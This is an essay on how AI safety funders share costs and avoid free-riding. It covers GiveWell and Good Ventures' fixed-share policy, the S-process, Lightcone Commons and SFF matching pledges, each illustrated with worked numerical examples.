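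*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the idea to a much broader class of games with no central authority to enforce an agreement. Each player makes a binding commitment that depends on what the others contribute. Oechssler calls the paper "very preliminary". In principle, a foundation could do something like this by publishing a binding letter, though other funders would have to trust that it couldn't withdraw.

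### How GiveWell and Good Ventures shared the bill

GiveWell and Good Ventures dealt with many of these problems in practice, though in funding global health charities. In December 2014, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* described two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap alone. Each has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give. GiveWell thought that, ideally, they would be honest and pay half each.

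Good Ventures was in D's position because it gave more than GiveWell expected from all its individual donors combined. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of the year and filled whatever gaps remained, other donors' choices between charities would have made almost no difference. GiveWell and Good Ventures therefore agreed to announce Good Ventures' grants before most individuals gave.

GiveWell also dealt with a donor who planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming programme. GiveWell thought the charity should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor's limit was $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken the gift into account, it would have steered $1 million less to the charity, leaving the total at $6.3 million. If the donor had given last without telling GiveWell, the total would have been $7.3 million. They agreed on $6.8 million, halfway between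 those two totals, so the donor's $1 million raised the charity's total by $500,000.

GiveWell soon offered the same compromise to any donor who told it they disagreed with its targets. The offer relied on good faith, because a donor who stayed silent could still hope for their gift to have its full effect. GiveWell acknowledged that some donors might wait or hide their gifts, but expected few to do so, partly because it would eventually learn what each charity had raised.

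Michelle Hutchinson, a reader of the first post, suggested a more cooperative answer. If Alice and Bob had similar values, one could fund the charity while the other funded the best alternative they could find together. This would remove the reason to bargain over who pays, but only for funders who agree on the best alternative.

The sums were larger when GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies for the foundation. It could fill whatever gaps other donors left, which would discourage them from giving. It could match them dollar for dollar, which would let them decide how much it gave and to whom. Or it could commit to a fixed share of each gap and give no more, whatever the others did.

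GiveWell chose the fixed share. It wanted Good Ventures to give whichever was larger, the full cost of the most valuable needs ($24.9 million) or half the cost of a wider set of good opportunities (about $44.4 million). GiveWell picked 50 percent partly because it was an obvious round number. A share calculated from what individuals would probably give would have rewarded them for giving less.

The refusal is believable because this policy accepts that some good work may go unfunded. GiveWell wouldn't take that risk with the most valuable needs, so anyone who knew which needs those were could still leave them to the largest funder.

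In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected that other donors hadn't started free-riding, so there was no need to bargain with them as though they had. He also argued that Good Ventures was so wealthy that its fair share might be more than 80 percent. But GiveWell was mainly concerned about the future. It thought that giving by individuals could grow a great deal, and that a foundation that filled every gap would prevent that growth.

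A fixed share also protects other donors less if unmet needs carry over to the next year. Suppose Good Ventures pays half of a $10 million gap and another donor then gives $1 million, which leaves $4 million instead of $5 million. If Good Ventures pays half of the remainder a year later, it gives $2 million instead of $2.5 million, displacing half of the donor's gift. After another year it has displaced three-quarters. GiveWell recognised in 2014 that gifts in one year could affect its grants in the next, but considered the link indirect and rough.

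GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016) records the views of an outside economist at Pennsylvania State University. Ali hadn't come across the fixed-share approach but thought it defensible. It gives other donors a clear target, and the largest donor moves first instead of all donors moving at once. He suggested a hybrid where Good Ventures would pay half, wait for others, and then fill part of what was left. If Good Ventures filled half of the remainder, an extra dollar from another donor would raise the total by 50 cents.

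Ali also expected donors to take a few years to notice that their gifts made no difference, but a handful of professional grantmakers would probably notice immediately. A large AI safety funder that quietly fills every gap is therefore likely to discourage other large funders sooner than Good Ventures would have discouraged the public.

Good Ventures abandoned the fixed share in 2016 and began giving to GiveWell's top charities from a set budget that didn't depend on the size of their funding gaps. One season of the fixed share was too short to show whether it led anyone else to give more.

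### Sharing the bill in AI safety

Coefficient Giving, which now advises Good Ventures, doesn't seem to have a fixed limit on its share of a grantee's budget. It was Resolution's only funder at the start, for example. But according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source.

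Such a limit can solve D's credibility problem. If the institute won't take more than half of its $10 million from D, D can't pay for everything even if it wants to. The others have to find $5 million, and each of them values the project at more than that. They can no longer wait for D to cover the rest, though they may still wait for one another. Coefficient Giving points out that a limit like this acts as an implicit match, since each dollar from another funder allows Good Ventures to give about one more.

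The limit works only if the institute would rather shrink than break it. An advocacy group might well choose to shrink, because people judge such groups by who funds them. Coefficient gives the example of a European policy group, which benefits from having identifiably European funders. A technical laboratory about to lose its staff would probably break the limit and take the money.

Coefficient Giving also says that it can typically offer other funders opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If that's right, new funders don't have to argue over who pays for the same projects. But Coefficient Giving is trying to attract those funders, and its estimate partly reflects projects that Good Ventures has chosen not to support, so it doesn't measure what a new donor would add to a typical project.

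The forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. It can tell each funder what the others plan without any of them signing a contract. But Coefficient also represents the largest funder, so the others may wonder whether it is trying to shift costs onto them.

Some funders would rather commit their money last. In a recorded conversation with Chen, Oliver Habryka discussed the S-process, which he helped build for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators rank the applicants, and the funders then decide how much money to put through each evaluator's ranking. Before committing another $1 million, a funder can see which grants it would fund. Habryka thinks this could attract new donors because it requires much less trust than setting up a foundation and hiring staff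 to run it.

He also thinks going last lets funders catch evaluators who game the system, for example by ranking a good organisation low because they expect others to support it. These evaluators are free-riding on the others to save their share of the money for projects that only they like. But Habryka acknowledges that a funder who planned to give $2 million can easily cut this to $200,000, or to nothing, at the last moment. Going last therefore gives the funder assurance but makes the applicants' funding less certain. Nor can every funder of the same project go last, since somebody has to commit while others are still undecided.

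Several funders can support one organisation without an elaborate mechanism, as they have with FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research and runs workshops. FAR.AI received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The principal supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum supports.

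The announcement mentions no threshold and no condition linking one funder's money to another's. The funders may have consulted one another or decided separately. Either way, FAR.AI's plans didn't require everyone to commit at once. It wanted to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, support at least 20 fellows a year and hold three large workshops annually instead of two. If one funder had dropped out, FAR.AI could have hired fewer people or held fewer events. Informal arrangements seem well suited to work like this, but FAR.AI's success is weaker evidence that they would suit a project that needs all $30 million before it can start.

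### From a few funders to hundreds

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion to AI safety by mid-2026, and says the field might eventually receive that much every year. How that growth would affect cooperation among funders depends on how many people make the decisions and how large the projects are.

More decision-makers could make a large project much harder to fund. If 300 donors who each valued the $10 million project at $70,000 replaced A, B and C, the total value would still be $21 million. At least 143 donors would have to take part, and if exactly 143 shared the bill equally, each would pay $69,930 and gain only $70. A donor who stayed out while the others paid would gain $70,000.

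Even a perfect agreement among 143 donors would collapse if reading it took $100 worth of each donor's time. Dixit and Olson similarly found that very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient outcome in their model. A, B and C don't have this problem, because when two of them share the bill, each gains at least $1.5 million, enough to cover substantial legal fees.

A small project may be better off with hundreds of potential donors than with a few. Many new donors could fund a $150,000 start-up alone, so it needs only one who doesn't want to wait. If each donor has a 1 percent chance of being unwilling to wait, the chance that at least one is unwilling is about 4 percent with four donors and 95 percent with 300. Bliss and Nalebuff's result is encouraging in this respect, though somebody still has to bring the project to the right donor's attention.

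Hundreds of donors might also act like a few if they follow the same advisers. Chen's impression is that Anthropic employees who can already sell shares mostly plan to give through Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs its own funds. Advisers who each represent a hundred donors could negotiate over a $10 million project much as A, B and C would. But they might not have the capacity to handle all the money. The forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* predicts that the new wealth will exceed what the two dominant grantmaking organisations can handle, even if both grow significantly.

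Ali suggested to GiveWell that a large group of donors could split into small teams of people who regularly give to similar charities. He had social pressure in mind, since people may give partly to be seen as generous. Teams would also make each member's gift matter more. Five donors who promise to raise $500,000 together will notice if one of them doesn't pay, and the organiser of a $10 million campaign would need to deal with only 20 such teams.

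## Splitting the bill by algorithm

Hundreds of donors can't negotiate over every project, and even three may argue at length about who pays what. Donors could instead agree on a formula once and let a computer divide each bill. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Jaan Tallinn's main channel for giving, has done something like this for more than six years with its S-process.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million for that year's round, compared with an earlier estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Lightspeed Grants, a sister programme, used the same software. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the two programmes ran side by side in one year with different evaluators but similar applicants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, puts the two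 programmes' total at more than $100 million.

### How the S-process works

Each evaluator reads the applications and draws a marginal value function for every organisation worth funding. This is a curve stating how much the evaluator values each further dollar given to that organisation. Suppose an evaluator called Iris is judging a laboratory that wants $500,000. She scores a dollar at 1 if it would do as much good as a dollar saved for next year. Her curve might look like this:

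| What the laboratory has received so far | Value of each dollar in the next $100,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| $100,000 | 8 |
| $200,000 | 6 |
| $300,000 | 4 |
| $400,000 | 2 |
| $500,000 | 0 |

The first $100,000 might keep the laboratory's best researcher from leaving, while the fifth $100,000 might buy equipment the laboratory could manage without. Adding up the value of each $100,000, Iris thinks that $500,000 for the laboratory would do as much good as $3 million saved.

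A second evaluator, Jonah, thinks the laboratory is worthless. He rates a team building a testing tool at 8, while Iris rates it at 0. Both rate a training course at 7. All these values fall by 2 for each $100,000 a project receives. A funder with $800,000 trusts Iris and Jonah equally, so each directs $400,000.

The computer now gives the two evaluators alternate turns of $100,000. On evaluator *i*'s turn, the money goes to the project whose next dollar *i* values most. For project *j*, that value is *mᵢⱼ*(*xⱼ*), where *xⱼ* is the total the project has received so far from both evaluators.

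| Turn | Evaluator | Value of own favourite | Value of course | Who gets $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iris | 10 | 7 | Laboratory |
| 2 | Jonah | 8 | 7 | Tool |
| 3 | Iris | 8 | 7 | Laboratory |
| 4 | Jonah | 6 | 7 | Course |
| 5 | Iris | 6 | 5 | Laboratory |
| 6 | Jonah | 6 | 5 | Tool |
| 7 | Iris | 4 | 5 | Course |
| 8 | Jonah | 4 | 3 | Tool |

The laboratory and the tool end up with $300,000 each, and the course with $200,000. On turn 5, Iris would have funded the course if Jonah hadn't just done so. Two foundations would normally have to talk to each other to work out which of them should fund it.

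The funder can also draw a curve for each evaluator, showing how much it values each additional dollar sent through them. Suppose it values the first dollar through Iris at 10 and the first through Jonah at 6, and each value falls by 1 for every $100,000 sent through that evaluator. It would then send $600,000 through Iris and $200,000 through Jonah, because the next dollar would be worth 4 through either of them. If the two again alternate until Jonah's money runs out, and Iris then allocates the rest of hers, the laboratory gets $400,000, the course $300,000 and the tool $100,000.

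The evaluators then argue about the result and redraw their curves. For example, Iris might report that a donor outside the round has given the course $100,000. She and Jonah both lower its starting value from 7 to 5. If they again direct $400,000 each, the course gets $100,000 from the round and the laboratory gets $400,000. The course has $200,000 in total either way, so the outside donor has in effect funded the laboratory instead. The S-process is very good at avoiding duplicate funding, which can mean complete displacement for an outside donor.

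The funders decide last, and their decisions can raise or lower the total. The 2025 round exceeded the top of its estimated range by $14 million.

### Why one enthusiast is enough

The laboratory got $300,000 although Jonah thought it was worthless. A committee that averaged the two evaluators' scores would have funded the course first, because it averages 7, while the laboratory averages 5 and the tool 4. In the simulation, the course was not funded until the fourth turn.

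The difference grows with the number of evaluators. Suppose each of ten evaluators has a different favourite, which they rate at 10 and the other nine rate at 0, and all ten rate the course at 7. Each evaluator's first $200,000 goes to their own favourite, so the course gets nothing until $2 million has been allocated. A committee that averaged the scores would fund the course first, because each favourite would average only 1.

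The case for this design is that good research proposals often look strange to most people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications in four SFF rounds, expects most new philanthropists to make safe, easily explained grants and miss the unusual or small ones (Zvi 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). He also thinks large regranting organisations tend to make correlated mistakes. Ten evaluators who each follow their own judgement will still make many mistakes, but they probably won't all make the same one.

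The drawback is that one evaluator's mistake is enough to get a bad project funded. If each of ten evaluators has an independent 5 percent chance of badly overrating some useless project, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them does. The damage is limited to the money that evaluator directs, and the funders can give them less to direct next time. That seems acceptable when the worst outcome is a wasted grant. It's less acceptable when a project could do harm, for instance by publishing a method that makes dangerous systems easier to build, because the other nine evaluators' doubts don't affect the calculation.

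### Projects that need all their money at once

Taking turns works well when each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, but badly for the kind of project that assurance contracts were designed for.

Suppose the course needs $300,000 to run and can do nothing with less. If Iris and Jonah drew their curves honestly, they would value the first $100,000 at zero, since it buys nothing by itself, and the simulation would never start funding the course. They could get around this by drawing a flat curve that values every dollar up to $300,000 at 7. If the funder has $800,000 to hand out, the course then gets its $300,000. But if the funder has only $500,000, the money runs out when the course has $200,000, which is too little to run it.

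People reviewing the results can top up the course or drop it, but they first have to notice the problem among 200 applicants and curves that keep changing. An assurance contract would automatically return the $200,000.

The calculation also treats every application separately. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* asks organisations not to submit two projects if they could carry out only one, because one funder might pay for the first and another for the second. A small institute with two such plans therefore has to choose one before it knows which the funders prefer.

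### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Habryka opened Lightcone Commons, a version of the S-process for other donors. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs the LessWrong forum. The platform is for anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year, including foundations and funds that want to bring their own evaluators. Habryka planned a round every three months.

Evaluators submit a "funding order", which sets out how they would distribute money if they were the only funder in the round. Funders can rank projects themselves, rank evaluators and defer to them, or do both. When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If funder *i* is giving *Bᵢ*, its share is

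*Bᵢ* / (the sum of *B* over all the funders who want the project).

For example, if two funders with budgets of $6 million and $3 million both want a $900,000 project, they pay $600,000 and $300,000, a tenth of each budget.

Two funders may disagree about how much funding is worthwhile. If the smaller funder thinks only the first $600,000 of $900,000 is worthwhile, the two share that part, with the larger funder paying $400,000 and the smaller $200,000. The larger funder pays the remaining $300,000 alone, for a total of $700,000.

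The rule splits the bill based on funders' budgets and ignores how much they value the project. The exact 20 percent bonus in Zubrickas's model made funders pay in proportion to how much they valued a project. That is arguably fairer, but the organiser had to know those values to set the bonus, whereas everyone on the platform can see a funder's budget.

On top of their grants, funders pay a fee of 3 percent to the platform and 2 percent to the evaluators. On the $900,000 project, the fees total $45,000, of which one funder pays $30,000 and the other $15,000. Funders who give large amounts get a discount. Funders commit nothing in advance and can leave any time before the round ends.

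### Who was in the first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. The table shows the funders he tentatively listed at the launch and what each would pay toward a project they all wanted. Several of the sums were approximate.

| Funder | Expected giving | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million | 41% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $5 million | 21% |
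| Anonymous donor | $3 million or more | 12% |
| Another anonymous donor | $2 million or more | 8% |
| Long Term Future Fund | $2 million | 8% |
| ARM Fund (AI Risk Mitigation Fund) | $2 million | 8% |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | $200,000 | 0.8% |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | $100,000 | 0.4% |

The platform has no threshold of its own, but Tallinn set one for his money. He would give his $10 million only if the other funders gave at least $10 million in total. Their listed sums add up to $14.3 million, enough to meet the condition. If Moskovitz had withdrawn his $5 million, the others' total would have fallen to $9.3 million, and the round could have shrunk by $15 million, from $24.3 million to $9.3 million. No other single withdrawal on the list would have broken the condition.

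By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants. The total is a poor measure of how much new money the platform attracted, because Tallinn, Moskovitz and the two funds already gave to AI safety. A better test would be how many projects got money from several funders who would each otherwise have left the project to the others.

### What the rule settles and what it leaves open

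Lightcone Commons solves the assurance problem differently from an assurance contract. At the end of a round, every funder locks in a budget and a funding order. If one funder makes a change, the others may respond with their own, and the round closes only when every funder has approved its final list of grants. They then have two months to pay, and Habryka will bar anyone who doesn't from all later rounds, so nobody has to commit money while wondering whether the others will.

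The formula also removes the haggling. Funders A, B and C, for example, valued a $10 million project at $8 million, $7 million and $6 million. If they were giving equal amounts in the round, each would pay $3.33 million, and they could settle the split in an afternoon.

But C still gains by leaving the project off its list, since A and B would rather pay $5 million each than lose it. A and B will see their bills rise before they approve anything and can complain to C, but C may not change its list. If the funders' revisions kept cycling without settling, Habryka would look for a compromise or remove a funder from the round, though he thinks this is very unlikely.

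The cost-sharing rule therefore lets funders choose whether to join the round and whether to fund each project. That may be why funders with very different views were willing to join. Many of them would presumably be driven away by a binding rule that made them help pay for projects they claimed not to want.

### Understating a project's value

Evaluators can free-ride in the same way. Suppose Iris, in the simulation, expects Jonah to support the training course and rates it zero, although she values it at 7. The computer then puts all $400,000 of her money into the laboratory, and Jonah pays for the whole course. The course still gets $200,000, and the laboratory gains $100,000 that would have gone to the tool.

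The table shows how much good each evaluator thinks the grants do, where $100,000 spent at a value of 10 per dollar counts as 10 points.

| | Jonah rates the course honestly | Jonah rates the course at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Iris rates the course honestly | Iris 36, Jonah 30 | Iris 31, Jonah 27 |
| Iris rates the course at 0 | Iris 40, Jonah 26 | Iris 28, Jonah 20 |

Iris gains 4 points at Jonah's expense, and copying her would only make Jonah worse off. If both did it, the course would get nothing, and each would be worse off than if both had been honest.

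Zvi accepts that evaluators can game the system a little, but says they can't do it without being obvious, "which defeats the purpose". He credits SFF with shutting out people who try. On Lightcone Commons, all funders and evaluators can see an evaluator's funding order by default, and funders can then trust that evaluator with less money. In the example, moving just $100,000 from Iris to Jonah would cancel her gain.

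Making scores visible is a good answer to crude gaming, because a zero for a course that every other evaluator likes would attract questions. But Iris can get the same grants by rating the course 5 instead of 7, and nobody could prove that 5 wasn't her honest opinion. Visibility seems more likely to keep gaming small than to stop it, and it depends on people knowing one another's views well enough to be surprised by a score.

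### Giving outside the platform

A funder can also lower its share by making its budget look smaller. Suppose the funder with $6 million plans to spend half of it on projects that nobody else wants. If it pays for those outside the platform, it gives only $3 million in the round. Its share of the $900,000 project drops from $600,000 to $450,000, and the other funder's share rises from $300,000 to $450,000. The same projects get funded, but the larger funder saves $150,000 on the shared project and up to another $150,000 in fees.

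Visible rankings don't help here, because the larger funder's ranking could be honest. The other funders would have to know what that funder was doing with the rest of its money. Lightcone Commons concedes that splitting costs according to how much each funder gives in the round "is not a perfect algorithm", but defends it as flexible and good enough.

The first round shows that the rule is fair only relative to the sum each funder chooses to bring. On the listed sums, Tallinn would pay twice as much as Moskovitz toward any project they both wanted. But if the rule also counted the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving was on track to commit in 2026, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, Moskovitz would pay nearly everything. He may have listed a small sum to try a new platform rather than to game the rule, and he had planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went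 well.

A funder could even read the applications and evaluations, leave before the lock-in, and fund its favourites directly. It would pay no fee, and the evaluators would earn nothing from its grants. Habryka's main protection is to speak to funders before they join, to check that they will treat applicants' information carefully and that there is a substantial chance they will distribute at least $50,000 in the coming round. This is practical with eight funders, but would be much harder with 300.

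Funders who stay save time in return for their fee. Habryka suggests setting aside about 10 hours for a funder who needs to find an evaluator to trust, and about 50 for one who wants to choose projects without evaluators. The platform also handles the paperwork. A busy Anthropic employee with $500,000 to give would pay $25,000 in fees, and might well prefer that to spending a working week on applications.

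### What an evaluator says went well and badly

Zvi still supports the S-process after four rounds. He reports that SFF's 2026 round had better tools than before, including AI tools, more money and much better projects. He would have been happy to see his choices receive far more money than the round had available. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) recalls that he struggled to find applicants worth funding in his first round, in 2021.

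Zvi's main complaint is that evaluators don't have enough time. The 2026 round had more than 200 applications left after a first filter, and SFF expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours. That is about nine minutes per application, with no time left for meetings. Zvi has spent more than 30 hours in every round, sometimes several times as much, but he still felt rushed in 2026 and thought the process was clearly breaking down. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, he had also found it impossible to investigate every promising applicant seriously and had relied heavily on rules of thumb.

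The algorithm's results are only as good as the curves. In the example, the difference between a 7 and a 5 decided where $100,000 went, and nine minutes is probably not enough to tell them apart. Zvi also found it hard to make one number reflect so many conflicting considerations, and he doesn't know how to fix that without making the process even more complicated.

SFF expects evaluators to at least skim every application, but Lightcone Commons tries to save time by letting them ignore those outside their field. Zvi plans to do this and stick to the areas he knows. Evaluators should be able to look harder at fewer projects, but an unusual application could fall outside everyone's area. That would be a pity, because the system's main strength is that one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded.

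Evaluators also have a financial interest in attracting funders. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000, whichever projects get the money. Habryka expects the work to take at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 in each round. The pay is good, but it rewards evaluators for persuading funders, who may take years to find out whether the grants did any good. Zvi is one of these paid evaluators, so his praise for the platform isn't independent. He also raises the concern that people might stop speaking frankly to someone who controls so much money, though he says this hasn't happened to him at SFF.

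Applicants complain about the wait for a decision. A commenter on the launch post calculated that it might take two to five months. Habryka replied that the average would be closer to two months after the first round, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027.

For urgent cases, a funder can give somebody it trusts a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the funders in the next round also decide to fund it, the first $10,000 they allocate to the project goes back into that person's budget. If they turn the project down, the budget stays $10,000 smaller, although they can refund part of it if the project came close to being funded. A team that is running out of money can therefore get paid before the other funders agree, as long as one person is confident enough to risk part of their budget.

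## Matching pledges: money released as others give

When a donor outside the S-process gave the training course $100,000, the evaluators lowered their scores and sent the course $100,000 less. Since 2025, SFF has also offered grants as matching pledges, in which it promises to add a set amount for each dollar that others give, up to a limit.

### How a match differs from a threshold

A match releases money dollar by dollar, whereas an assurance contract releases all of it or none. Matching also lowers the price of giving. If the matcher adds *m* dollars for each dollar given, a donor pays 1/(1 + *m*) dollars for each dollar the recipient gets. That is 80 cents when the matcher adds 25 cents, 50 cents when it adds a dollar, and 20 cents when it adds four dollars.

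Matching can overcome free-riding when research is divisible, because it lowers the price each funder pays. Funders A and B each valued a $10 million programme at $8 million, and half the money bought half the research. Each dollar from A would therefore have bought research worth only 80 cents to A, so A gave nothing. If a third party adds *m* dollars to each dollar A gives, A's dollar buys research worth 0.8(1 + *m*) dollars to A, which is more than a dollar if *m* is above 0.25. A match of 30 cents per dollar would make giving worthwhile for both funders, whatever the other did. Completing the programme would cost the third party about $2.3 million.

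A match does less for a project that needs the full $10 million before it can start. Suppose the third party adds 25 cents per dollar, up to $2 million, and A and B are each asked for $4 million. If both give, each gains $4 million. If only one gives, it loses $4 million, because the match brings the total to only $5 million. Each should give if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that the other will. Without the match, that chance would have to be more than 62.5 percent. An assurance contract would remove the risk entirely, without requiring $2 million from a third party.

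A funder can combine the two devices by promising a lump sum only if other gifts reach a stated total. Fundraisers often call this a challenge gift. One example is Tallinn's $10 million for Lightcone Commons, conditional on $10 million from the other funders. The condition protects only the challenger's money. If the third party promises to give $2 million once A and B have given a total of $8 million, and only A gives, A still loses $4 million unless its own pledge is refundable.

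Anik, Norton and Ariely (2014), in *Contingent Match Incentives Increase Donations*, tested a similar hybrid, in which a match took effect only if a certain percentage of other people gave. A 75 percent threshold worked best at getting people to commit to recurring donations. They thought this was because people took it as a sign that most others would give, but still saw it as achievable.

### What applicants choose

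The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the programme's rules. Applicants, rather than the funder, choose most of the terms:

- The matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar raised.
- The baseline, which is how much they want as a standard grant before any of the money becomes a match.
- The target for outside donations. Multiplied by the rate, this gives the largest possible match.
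- The deadline. In 2025 the options were the end of December or the end of one of the next three quarters.
- Any donors whose gifts shouldn't count. An institute might exclude a regular large donor if it wants to use the match to find new ones.

SFF illustrates the rules with an imaginary Beta Institute, which asks for a baseline of $35,000, a rate of $2 per dollar and a target of $50,000. Its match can therefore be at most $100,000. The first $35,000 of any recommendation is a standard grant, the next $100,000 is a match, and anything above that is a standard grant again.

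| Total recommendation | Standard grant | Matching pledge | Outside gifts needed to claim the whole match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | none | none |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | $32,500 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

After each quarter, recipients send SFF copies of their donor acknowledgements. SFF checks the gifts and arranges payment from the funder. Recipients don't have to reach their target, because SFF intends to match whatever part of it they raise. But they must be owed at least $10,000 in matching money for a quarter before they can claim any.

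For a small recipient, this minimum works like a threshold. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software to simulate competition between AI developers, had a dollar-for-dollar match of up to $26,000 and told donors that it had to raise $10,000 to receive any of it. If it raised only $9,000, it would keep the donations but get no match.

The pledges aren't legally binding, and SFF warns that some payments might fall through. An outside gift can count even if the donor promised it before the match existed or has never heard of the match, as long as the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline. Gifts from Tallinn, or from organisations he funds, don't count.

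### The leverage multiplier

SFF's algorithm favours applicants who ask for a match, because their grants may bring in outside money. It first runs the S-process as if there were no matches. It then calculates a leverage multiplier for each applicant, which is the expected value of the grant with the outside money divided by its value without it. Finally, it multiplies the evaluators' marginal value functions by this multiplier and runs the process again.

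Suppose Iris is the only evaluator and has $300,000 to allocate. She values successive $100,000 grants to the laboratory at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points, and grants to the course at 7, 5 and 3. Without matches, the laboratory gets $200,000, worth 18 points, and the course gets $100,000. If the laboratory asks for all its money as a match and is certain to claim it, its multiplier depends on the rate it chose:

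| Added per dollar raised | Outside gifts needed | Value with outside gifts | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $50,000 | 21 | 1.17 |
| $1 | $200,000 | 28 | 1.56 |
| $0.25 | $800,000 | 30 | 1.67 |

A match at a lower rate gets a higher multiplier but is harder to claim in full, and the algorithm accounts for this. If the laboratory were expected to claim only half of a dollar-for-dollar match, it would receive $100,000 from the funder and $100,000 from donors. On the plainest reading of SFF's description, that is worth the same 18 points as before, so the multiplier would be 1 and the laboratory would get no advantage.

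The multiplier can also direct too much money to one project. At the dollar-for-dollar rate, the laboratory's third $100,000 scores 6 × 1.56, or 9.3, which is higher than the course's 7, so the laboratory gets all $300,000. If it raises another $300,000, it has more than it can use, and the total value is 30 points. Giving it a $200,000 match and the course $100,000 would have produced 35. The multiplier raises the score of the laboratory's next dollar even though outside gifts make that dollar less valuable. The 30 points are still better than the 25 Iris would have gotten without a match, provided the donors wouldn't have given anyway. SFF describes the calculation as an outline that it might change, and evaluators can adjust their curves if they notice a result like this.

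### What the 2025 round pledged

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $8.83 million in new matching pledges to 29 recipients in 2025. It had already awarded another $0.88 million in matches through its scheme for early grants. Together, these matches made up 28 percent of the round's $34.33 million. The forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of the whole round went to AI work.

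Of the 29 recipients, 22 chose a dollar-for-dollar match and four chose the lowest rate, 25 cents per dollar given. To claim all $8.83 million, the recipients would need about $15.4 million in outside gifts, including $9.1 million for the four with the lowest rate.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't seem to have published how much recipients claimed, although the last deadline passed on 30 September 2026. The programme continued that year, when SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds.

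The largest match went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the institute raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and secured the full $1.6 million match. About 71 percent of the donations arrived on or after Christmas Day, including $582,427 on 31 December, the last day of the match. The deadline probably helped, but many Americans give at the end of the year anyway for tax reasons.

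MIRI still fell well short of its $6 million goal. Its two largest gifts, $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, came early in 2026, soon after the match had closed, so neither was matched.

### AI Safety Camp's match

AI Safety Camp had a smaller match and more trouble filling it. SFF offered to match donations dollar for dollar, up to $110,000, until the end of March 2026. The camp's donation page shows the first $20,000 in donations. Two donors gave $15,000 of that for projects that aim to stop or pause AI development, and the other $5,000 was unrestricted.

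AI Safety Camp then asked for $90,000 on Manifund, exactly what remained of the match. Its later appeal put the remainder at $50,000. The difference equals a single $40,000 gift in Manifund's records, where the other four gifts to that edition total $290. So the camp seems to have raised at least $60,000 toward the match, two-thirds of it from one donor. It is unclear whether the camp raised the rest.

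AI Safety Camp had relied on a threshold for its tenth edition. When five donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, the camp warned that they would get their money back unless another $21,000 came in. The organisers asked Manifund to extend the deadline by two weeks so that the campaign wouldn't be cancelled, and it eventually raised about $60,000.

The two campaigns raised similar sums, but they were years apart and had different donors, so this doesn't show that a match and a threshold work equally well. The camp could have lost every pledge by falling just short of the threshold, whereas with the match it kept each gift and could lose only the matching money it hadn't yet claimed.

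### Field experiments on matching

*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment in which about 50,000 past donors to a liberal political charity in the United States received letters asking for money. A third received an ordinary appeal. The rest received one that also offered to match each dollar they gave with one, two or three more. The offer of a match raised the share who gave from 1.8 to 2.2 percent and increased donations per letter, not counting the matching money, by 19 percent. Larger matches worked no better than a dollar for a dollar.

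A match also shows people that a wealthy donor supports the cause, which might encourage them to give even if the match didn't lower the price of giving. *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* (Rondeau and List, 2008) compared a match with the announcement of a large gift in a mailing to about 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada. The paper calls the announced gift a challenge gift, although it wasn't conditional on what others gave. The challenge gift increased donations, but the match did not.

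In *Matched Fundraising*, Huck and Rasul (2011) separated the two effects more clearly in a mailing to 14,000 people who had attended the Bavarian State Opera. The letters asked for money for a youth project, and some mentioned a lead donor with €60,000 to give.

| What the letter offered | Average gift from those who gave | Average including the match |
|---|---|---|
| No lead donor | €74 | €74 |
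| Lead donor gives €60,000 outright | €132 | €132 |
| Lead donor adds 50 cents per euro | €101 | €151 |
| Lead donor adds €1 per euro | €92 | €185 |

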